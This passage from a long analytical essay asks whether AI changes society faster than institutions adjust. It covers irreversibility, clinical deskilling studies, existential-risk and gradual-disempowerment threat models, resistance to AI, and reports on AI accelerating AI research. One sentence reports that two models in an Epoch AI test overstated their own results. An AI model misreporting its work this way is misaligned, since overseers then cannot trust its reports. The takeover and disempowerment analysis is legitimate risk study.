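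Of the three, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with pace, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, a month before the last of Europe's high-risk duties begin.

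## Irreversible change, collapse and extinction

Premise 4 is that some of the harm that occurs before societies adjust can't be repaired. For example, a safety law that starts in 2028 can stop a harm from continuing, but it can't always undo what happened before then. Irreparable harm could range from the loss of a craft to human extinction, and evidence that AI could destroy a craft doesn't show that it could cause extinction.

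### What makes a change irreversible

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build on Aviel Verbruggen's 2013 definition of irreversible change. Under this definition, a change is irreversible if it lasts a long time, nobody can undo it except perhaps at enormous cost, and it creates or destroys something that has no working substitute. A fire that destroys a warehouse doesn't meet the last condition, because another warehouse can do the same job.

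Nobody can prove that people will never undo a change. A change is practically irreversible if people can't undo it with the means available once it has happened, so it may not be permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest, for instance, that very advanced AI might remove seemingly irreversible inequalities left by colonialism, though it might also strengthen them.

A technology can become irreversible because people depend on it, as they do on electricity, or because it changes their incentives. Nuclear weapons are an example of the latter, since a country that gives them up still has to account for rivals who know how to build them.

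Lock-in is a related idea. It means dependence on an earlier choice so strong that changing course becomes extremely costly. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from a typewriter patent of 1878. Many people think other arrangements of the keys would be better, and a computer user can switch to one in a minute, but hardly anyone does, because they have all learned the old one. Lock-in doesn't always last. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and a single standard later replaced them, as Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*

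Neither term implies that the result is bad. The standard railway gauge is also very hard to change now, and it lets trains cross the country. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" without judging the path taken, and their three proposed levels of transformative AI are based on the size of a change, whether it is good or bad.

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison | AI that might do it |
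|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Widespread AI surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that people control in ordinary language, automated decision-making |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, with radical effects on measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most jobs, or much of science |

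The industrial revolution is at the top of this table, and few people would want to reverse it. Premise 4 needs a different scale, one that measures how much people lose and whether they can get it back.

### From disruption to extinction

| Degree of harm | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible disruption | People can restore what they lost, though it may take years | Doctors who get worse at working without AI |
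| Harmful irreversible change | People can't restore what they lost, but society goes on and can still choose its direction | A skill that nobody is left to teach |
| Unrecoverable collapse or disempowerment | Survivors can never rebuild a viable civilization, or people permanently lose their influence over it | None so far on a world scale |
| Extinction | Nobody is left alive | None |

An irreversible change can matter more for the harm it makes possible than for the damage it does. Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is one example, since it would remain even if governments dismantled their warheads. Nuclear weapons have done far less damage since 1945 than they could have, and the main harm is a standing risk of war on a scale that used to be impossible.

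Most people don't consider dependence on electricity a harm, but it makes other failures more harmful. A blackout of several weeks would kill hospital patients and cut off water supplies, whereas a town in 1850 had no electricity to lose. A society that comes to depend on AI could likewise benefit from it until a failure leaves the society worse off.

Some losses are also irreversible for individuals but not for society. A 60-year-old who gives up looking for work after automation may never return, but the workforce recovers as younger people join it. Premise 4 is trivially true of individuals, because almost any technology permanently harms someone. It adds to the claim about pace only if it holds for societies, or at least for large groups within them.

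### Whether doctors are losing their skills

Colonoscopy has become the standard example of AI eroding a skill. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after AI had become routine. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told reporters that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI might be part of the cause (Fortune, 2025).

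The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

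| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they learned nothing measurable from it. Their group's average was still higher in the last period than at the start, but the three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 56 procedures between them in that period, which raised the average. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each procedure, the gain disappeared.

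The Norwegian result weakens the Polish one but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, and the Polish fall was six. The two studies also counted slightly different things. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

Even if AI caused the entire fall in Poland, the disruption would be reversible. The doctors still know how to examine a bowel, and a clinic could have them do some procedures without AI to stay in practice. They would miss more adenomas only when the software was unavailable. Giving up AI to protect doctors' skills might also harm patients. In one of the randomized trials Sánchez reviews, doctors using AI found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

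A generation that never learns the skill is a harder case. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability they had, from "never-skilling", in which they never gain it because AI does the work that would have taught them. A third danger is "mis-skilling", in which they learn the AI's mistakes. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that overreliance on AI may harm early-career doctors most.

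Never-skilling becomes harder to reverse as fewer teachers remain. Suppose specialists work for 30 years after they qualify. If a field trains nobody for ten years, it loses about a third of its specialists, and the rest can still train new ones, though they will be busy. If it trains nobody for 30 years, the last specialist retires. Textbooks and recordings would remain, but people would have to rediscover by trial and error whatever specialists had only shown each other. A hospital or law firm that stops hiring juniors therefore has a long time to reverse the decision, provided somebody notices that new specialists are no longer being trained. Slow adjustment could plausibly cause irreversible harm in this way, but only after decades of neglect, and the harm would be much less severe than collapse.

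### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's 2020 definition concerns the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity would lose that potential if it went extinct, if a few survivors could never rebuild, or if billions of people lived on under a regime that nobody could ever remove.

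The definitions differ on whose future counts. If humans died out but left intelligent successors who flourished, this might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but it would be under Ord's unless "humanity" included the successors. Both definitions also require a judgement about which futures are worth having, so measuring deaths or economic output cannot settle whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe.

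Existential catastrophe is much worse than what people usually call a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could, for example, kill several million people or severely disrupt the world's social and political order. The Covid-19 pandemic meets that standard, but it did not destroy humanity's long-term potential.

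Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from global disruption to the collapse of civilization to extinction needs its own evidence. Collapse doesn't imply extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Even two centuries without recovery would show only that recovery was slow, not that the collapse was permanent, unless something had made recovery impossible.

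They express part of this as a formula:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a civilization-scale catastrophe, but one puts Q at 98% and the other at 50%. The first gets a 0.2% chance of an existential outcome by this route and the second gets 5%, a 25-fold difference that comes entirely from Q. Most research on AI and society concerns the chance of disruption, and very little of it is relevant to Q.

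The last term of the formula covers outcomes that happen without any disaster. Of the two best-known accounts of slow existential risk from AI, Kasirzadeh's includes a catastrophe, but gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

### Many smaller harms and one shock

Ord took a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event", and most writing about existential risk from AI has imagined one, usually a takeover by a superhuman machine. Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative pathway instead. Her argument has roughly five steps:

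1. AI causes many separate harms, none of which threatens civilization by itself.
2. Economies, governments and armed forces depend on one another, so harm to one spreads to the others.
3. The harms reinforce one another faster than societies repair them, and societies become less resilient.
4. Eventually a shock that they could once have absorbed sets off a chain of failures.
5. They never recover.

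Her illustration is set in 2040 and uses the acronym MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices have become entry points for criminals, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

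The first two steps are easy to accept. Fraud, fake images and lost jobs already exist in some form, and a long blackout would damage more than the power companies. Kasirzadeh usefully adds that researchers who study such everyday harms and researchers who study human extinction may be looking at different stages of one process. If so, the combined harm could become intolerable even though each regulator saw only tolerable problems in its own sector. She recommends that regulators share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

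The third step is much weaker. Kasirzadeh compares the harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually small. But carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the air for centuries, whereas a bank can close a security hole. Whether the harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them.

Suppose damage starts at zero, AI adds 10 units a year, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. The total would approach 50 units but never exceed it. If collapse becomes possible at 60 units, society would never reach that point, but if the threshold is 40, society would reach it in the eighth year. Halving the new damage to 5 units a year would keep the total below 25. Now suppose that damage is already at 50, AI still adds 10 units a year, and overstretched institutions can repair only a tenth of the existing damage each year. The total would rise towards 100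 and pass 60 in the third year.

Pace and the threshold both matter in this example, but Kasirzadeh does not specify the threshold. She lists what people would need to set it, such as risk assessments, historical precedents and continual monitoring, and leaves the value to other work. She also treats the search for early warning signs as an open question. That is reasonable for a philosophical paper, but readers can't use her account to judge whether the world in 2026 is close to the threshold. She replies to the objection that the model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is realistic and shows what to monitor, but a monitoring agency would also need to know which readings should alarm it.

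The last step has the least support. To the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread everywhere, but societies mostly recovered from it, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and companies ship vaccines. Her scenario stops at widespread war and disorder. Survivors would still have books, tools and farmland, and millions of them would know how a power station works. To show that the collapse would be permanent, Kasirzadeh would have to explain what would stop survivors from rebuilding.

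### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which society keeps functioning. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mostly because these systems depend on people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence simply because the systems don't work without them, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where people lacked that influence.

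About 60% of American economic output pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Workers earn money and spend it, so companies do well by making what people want. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to households, and companies would have less reason to serve them. Competition would push each company in this direction even if its managers regretted the result.

Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems can also produce and spread ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers reported on them, so the text entered the training data of later models.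 Other companies' models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

The state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states" as a partial precedent. These states live on income such as oil revenue, and often answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI to police its streets would need its citizens even less.

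Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure the basics, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment would threaten people's survival, but Kulveit and colleagues also regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares only about how well people live might not call a comfortable life without power a catastrophe.

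Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another only moves the problem from one to another. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken any rule that kept people in work.

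This argument about burdens is the paper's strongest, because it explains why an obvious remedy might fail. The claim that institutions serve people only when the institutions depend on them is more doubtful. Norway remains a democracy despite its large oil income, although it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. These cases suggest that people can keep deliberate influence, such as the vote, after they stop being economically useful, at least where laws and habits already protected it. That influence might not last if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, since today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire.

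Kulveit and colleagues also don't say how far labour's share of income would have to fall before a government stopped listening to its citizens, or how anyone would recognize the last point at which people could still reverse the process. They admit that measuring disempowerment is hard, but propose indicators including AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. The evidence on work suggests the process had barely begun in 2026, when American workers used AI in about 6% of their working hours. The process would also require AI that could replace people in nearly every role, which bears on premise 5.

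The claim that disempowerment would be permanent again needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to take them back. Disempowerment becomes existential only if those means disappear for good. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why they might, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario includes no such reason for collapse to be permanent. A state with enough AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone, so protest, the last resort of people without other influence, might no longer work.

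### Resistance and the "social singularity"

Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, objects that people in both accounts resist remarkably little. He agrees that slow routes to disaster deserve attention and that it makes sense to consider the economy, politics and culture together. But in his view, both accounts include only feedback that makes the harm worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down, as when people who lose their jobs to AI organize, vote or strike against it.

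English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and union demands for rules on its use. The people AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the machine-breakers were.

He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that disempowerment would be global. Europe regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, so AI is likely to spread at different speeds and meet different reactions. A country that kept human officials and teachers would give others a working alternative to copy, making the loss elsewhere less permanent.

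The criticism is partly unfair, because resistance appears in both accounts, though it never succeeds. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest only to argue that it may fail. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, but governments respond with more surveillance, and the riots in her scenario only deepen the crisis. Neither account shows that resistance must fail, and in the calculation above, even a moderate cut in the yearly damage would keep the total below the threshold.

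Jedlička proposes the concept of a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological singularity. He compares it to a bank run, in which even a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believe that superhuman AI is near may take to the streets, elect a government that bans it or start a race to build it first. The reaction can even be strong enough to stop the technology, so that the expectation turns out to be wrong.

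Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for people investing less in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. This matters for the claim about pace because it requires only a widespread belief that advanced AI is coming, not advanced AI itself. American students have already been leaving computer science, apparently partly because they expect AI to do the work. If many fields went the same way, they could run short of trained people before AI could replace them, and the shortage would itself be a reason to use AI.

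Falling enrolment is far from a break in society, however, and Jedlička doesn't specify where such a break begins. He says a social singularity is more than protest or regulatory delay and must be powerful enough to redirect AI itself. Historians might recognize one afterwards by that test, but it would be difficult to identify at the time. He acknowledges that his framework is not a predictive model and that events could match the gradual accounts for years before unrest broke out.

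### Whether resistance lowers the risk

Resistance can reduce the harm from AI or add to it, depending largely on what it targets. A union that negotiates limits on automation, for example, reduces the damage at its source. Sabotaging data centres may also slow AI down, but in Kasirzadeh's terms it is another harm for society to absorb, because it damages hospitals and banks that use the same computers and gives the government a reason for more surveillance.

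Failed resistance can be worse than none. Jedlička points out that a government that suppresses a revolt may emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades or fix a society's path permanently. This harmful lock-in could happen without AI doing anything new. Conflict between countries is a similar danger. A government that fears falling behind a rival may override its citizens' objections, and in the extreme case the two may go to war. Differences between countries do, however, make a single worldwide failure less likely, because some places would escape the worst and could help the others recover.

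A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. When American screenwriters stopped work in 2023, studios could not replace them, and the writers won limits on the use of AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, the same strike would achieve little once a studio could get good scripts without writers. People therefore have the most power to resist while employers and governments still depend on them. But that is also when AI has harmed the fewest of them, so most have little reason to resist.

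## Whether these harms need strong AI

A film studio needs much better AI to replace its writers than a student needs to produce a passable essay. According to premise 5, neither harm requires strong AI or a singularity. That may well be true of the essay but not of replacing writers. One way to test the premise is to imagine that AI never improves beyond its current level.

### If AI stopped improving

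Suppose that from 5 December 2026 no AI system could do anything that the best systems can't already do, including unreleased models such as the ones that found flaws in internet cryptography. More people could still adopt AI, companies could build it into more products and cut its price, and weaker developers could catch up with the leaders. A harm that would keep growing under these conditions doesn't depend on AI better than today's.

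| Harm | Least capability it needs | Would it grow after a freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, homework and court filings that no longer show effort | Fluent text | Yes, until nearly everyone who would use AI this way does |
| Dependence and delusions that chatbots encourage | Agreeable conversation | Yes, as more people confide in chatbots |
| Fraud | Convincing messages and imitated voices | Yes, but defenders would face methods that change less |
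| Broken encryption | Expert ability in a few branches of mathematics | Yes at first, then less as organisations replace old methods |
| Job loss | Acceptable work on particular tasks, for less than a person costs | Yes, up to the share of work that today's AI can do |
| Skills that nobody learns any more | Good results on the tasks that used to train beginners | Yes, over decades |
| Collapse through many smaller harms | Perhaps no more than the harms above, plus a shock | Unclear, because nobody knows the threshold |
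| Gradual disempowerment | Machines that outcompete people in almost every role | Somewhat, but it would stall |

People disagree about whether today's best systems already count as strong AI. That hardly matters for harms from people using chatbots to write letters or do homework, or confiding in them, because much weaker chatbots were good enough for these uses.

Filters that rely on effort, such as cover letters, would keep failing. In May 2026, 38% of American adults still weren't using AI, and any of them who start using it to apply for jobs will add to the number of low-effort applications. The problem would stop growing once nearly every applicant used AI, because cover letters that are already useless to employers can't become less useful. Better models might reduce some of the harm. A more accurate chatbot, for instance, would invent fewer court cases.

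If the most capable AI models stopped improving, people would probably still keep finding new weaknesses in encryption for a while. Anthropic could have the model that weakened HAWK in 60 hours spend as long on each of many other schemes, and developers a few months behind could soon run searches of their own. But models of fixed ability can find only so many weaknesses, so the schemes that survived would be safer to rely on than they are now.

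Job loss would also continue if AI stopped improving. In Levy Yeyati's retraining model, AI eventually automates a fixed share of work and only the timing varies, which is roughly what a freeze in capabilities would look like. Use could still grow a lot without better AI. Medical secretaries, for instance, use AI far less than their work would allow.

The damage would depend on how much work today's systems could take over. Suppose they could take over 10%, and adoption takes 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. At the peak, 1% of the workforce would lose their jobs each year, four times as many as retirement from those jobs could absorb. If displacement stayed at that rate, a displaced worker would wait about 12 months for new work, given the retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati assumes. This would hurt a lot of people, but the wait would be much shorter than the almost four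 years that the same model gives for a queue ten times as long.

A freeze would also make adaptation much easier. A conference committee could write its rules once, and researchers could finish a study of AI companions before the product changed. In the one-variable model of adjustment, a freeze would limit the total change, and a system can survive a limited change even if it couldn't keep up with that pace indefinitely. AI no better than today's could still do much more harm than it has so far, and some of that harm would be permanent for the people affected, such as a worker who gives up and retires, but societies might still catch up.

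### What disempowerment needs

Disempowerment is different because people would keep every role that AI couldn't fill. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because machines become more competitive than them in almost all of society's functions, including decision-making, art and companionship. They contrast this with earlier automation, which made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. If AI stopped improving while there were still many jobs it couldn't do, employers and governments would still need people to do them.

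That requirement is slightly weaker than strong AI, because a machine can outcompete a person without being as good. Suppose a translator's work brings an employer $60 an hour and costs $40, leaving $20. If an AI system's work brings in only $30 an hour but costs $1, it leaves $29, so the employer switches to the AI even though its work is worth half as much. Kulveit and colleagues add that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Low cost matters less in surgery, where one serious mistake can outweigh years of savings.

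One half of premise 5 can therefore be true without the other. Kulveit and colleagues think a long series of small improvements would be enough to cause gradual disempowerment, without a singularity or even a sudden jump in ability. But by the end of that series, AI would have to do nearly everything that makes people useful to institutions.

### Too weak to matter, or too strong to count

A critic could generalize this into a dilemma. If AI falls short of strong AI, people have to supervise it, correct it and do the tasks it can't, which gives institutions time to adapt. If AI can take over new kinds of work as soon as anyone thinks of them, it leaves no such time, but then it is effectively strong AI. The critic would conclude that no AI is both weak enough to satisfy premise 5 and fast enough to cause the harm.

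The weak-AI side of the dilemma leaves out technologies that permanently change a single domain. Nuclear weapons have no intelligence, yet they permanently changed warfare. Fission was discovered at the end of 1938, the United States used two bombs in August 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. A possible software example is a program that could do nothing except recover people's private encryption keys from their public ones. If somebody published it tomorrow, anyone relying on those keys would have no time to adapt.

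An AI system's weakness does not reliably slow its adoption. Hospitals widely used the Epic Sepsis Model before researchers found that it gave no useful early warning. Having time to adapt also helps only if people use it. Industrial machines such as steam-powered looms involved no AI, yet American states took more than forty years to pass the compensation laws that industrial accidents made necessary.

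Still, the critic is partly right, because a narrow technology leaves the rest of society working. If encryption failed, engineers, courts and governments could all help repair the damage, and banks might reopen the branches they had closed. A permanent loss in one domain is therefore much more plausible than a permanent loss everywhere.

A tool can be widely used without having general ability, so these harms don't require strong AI. An electric motor only turns things, but almost every factory and kitchen has one. Institutions come under pressure when many people start doing something new at once, which only requires a tool that is good enough and easy to get. OpenAI greatly increased the use of its "thinking" models by changing a default. Several limited systems can also arrive together. In the same year, a school may have to deal with AI-written essays, fake images of pupils and chatbots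 used by lonely teenagers, none of which requires a system with general ability.

This reply gets weaker as the systems cover more of what people do. If 500 specialised programs together did almost every job, a worker who could not find other work would be as badly off as if one strong AI had done them all. The dilemma therefore largely succeeds against claims of full disempowerment, though it fails against claims of harm to particular institutions.

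### A century in a decade

A third possibility is that AI short of strong AI could speed up everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In that imagined decade, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

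MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and institutions mostly don't. If thought and conversation had also become ten times as fast, the same events would have happened, only on different dates. To illustrate this, they offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances from 1925 to 2025 at its actual speed, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

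The second version is the better guide to what institutions would face, because the 31-hour missile crisis assumes that diplomacy speeds up along with technology. If only technology did, Kennedy might still have had his thirteen days, but with perhaps ten times as many new developments to deal with. Governments would then need more people who can handle crises and a good way of deciding which to ignore, rather than the faster procedures they would need if they had too few hours for each crisis.

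These harms don't depend on what causes the acceleration. They would also arise if human scientists had somehow become ten times as productive. But a thought experiment can't show that a tenfold acceleration will happen, and the argument that it will relies on something close to strong AI.

That argument starts from the growth of research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at about 4% a year for humans. They estimate that the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the models' efficiency about tenfold, so AI's research effort grows about 25-fold. At that rate, AI's research effort would be about a twenty-fifth of human effort one year before matching it, and about 25 times human effort one year after. This is how they get a century of progress in less than a decade, though they expect smaller gains in fields such as drug development, where researchers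 must wait for slow experiments.

The calculation results in a large acceleration only if AI can replace human researchers, because copying a system that only assists them doesn't add researchers. Someone who doubts that AI will reach that point can still accept the thought experiment's conclusion about institutions, but would need other evidence that a large acceleration is coming.

### AI's part in AI research

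Such an acceleration would probably appear first in AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did the work, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how far AI had automated it. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

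The ratings have an obvious weakness, since they come from Anthropic's own model. The 26% is also Claude's share of the work, not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, so Anthropic would work about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller, because people have to check its output.

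Experts also disagree about how much progress speeds up when people work faster, since experiments still have to wait for computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a boost to staff productivity about ten times as large as the one it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued in response that this would imply roughly a fortyfold boost to researchers' speed, and gave fivefold as a guess at what would be enough.

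OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Results varied a lot by type of work. Agents failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

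OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives a reason why progress could lag behind such figures. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and those tasks then limit how fast the research moves. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors)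 a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could need more and more help from AI to keep progressing at the same rate. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and things may have changed.

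Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. This is only one task, and OpenAI staff told interviewers that AI had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, the results suggest that in autumn 2026 AI was much better at carrying out research than at coming up with the ideas.

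METR, an outside organization, estimates that Anthropic's overall rate of progress has roughly doubled (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Its staff studied internal data and interviewed employees over 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so nobody else can check the conclusion. METR did confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

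Benchmarks may overstate how much AI can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task that AI can complete four times out of five. The estimates from benchmark trends are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's own data, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. A task length of a month on the benchmark trend would therefore be closer to a day in the companies' data.

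### Acceleration without a singularity

A doubling of speed is compatible with several futures. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and the next takes six.

| What happens next | Months for the first four generations | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| The speed stays doubled | 12, 6, 6, 6 | 5.5 years |
| Progress keeps accelerating, but by less each time | 12, 6, 4, 3 | About 3 years |
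| Every generation takes half as long as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Just under 2 years |

Only the last pattern is a singularity in the mathematical sense, because any number of generations would fit into two years. In practice, developers would run out of chips or electricity first. All three patterns begin with the same doubling, so METR's finding is not enough to tell them apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such an explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

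Even the mildest pattern would strengthen the claim about pace. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will take effect six years and eight months after the Act was proposed. If AI progress ran at twice its old speed for that long, lawmakers would have to deal with more than 13 years' worth of progress at the old speed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration, which is still not a runaway but would fit a year's progress into four months. At that rate, the same period would contain 20 years' worth of progress.

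The one-variable model shows a similar danger. The system can follow a change forever at speed 0.9, but if the speed doubles to 1.8, the largest total change it can survive is about 3.4.

What people have to adjust to depends on how widely AI is used as well as what it can do, and there is little sign that adoption has doubled in speed. The share of American work hours in which people used AI rose by only about two percentage points in the nearly two years to mid-2026. Faster research would at first mostly add abilities that few people use. That gives institutions some time, but a new product or a changed default could bring several years' worth of those abilities into wide use at once.

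Developers could choose to go more slowly. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to have the option of a pause "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". But limiting one model may do little to slow a laboratory as a whole. According to OpenAI's September report, when the company restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power they used in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed.

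Acceleration also affects how much premise 5 matters. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, AI short of strong AI has perhaps a year or two left to cause harm by itself. The slowest harms, such as a profession disappearing because nobody trains for it, would hardly have begun. If progress instead continues at the steady rate that Google DeepMind reported in October, that period could last much longer, giving those slow harms time to develop without strong AI.
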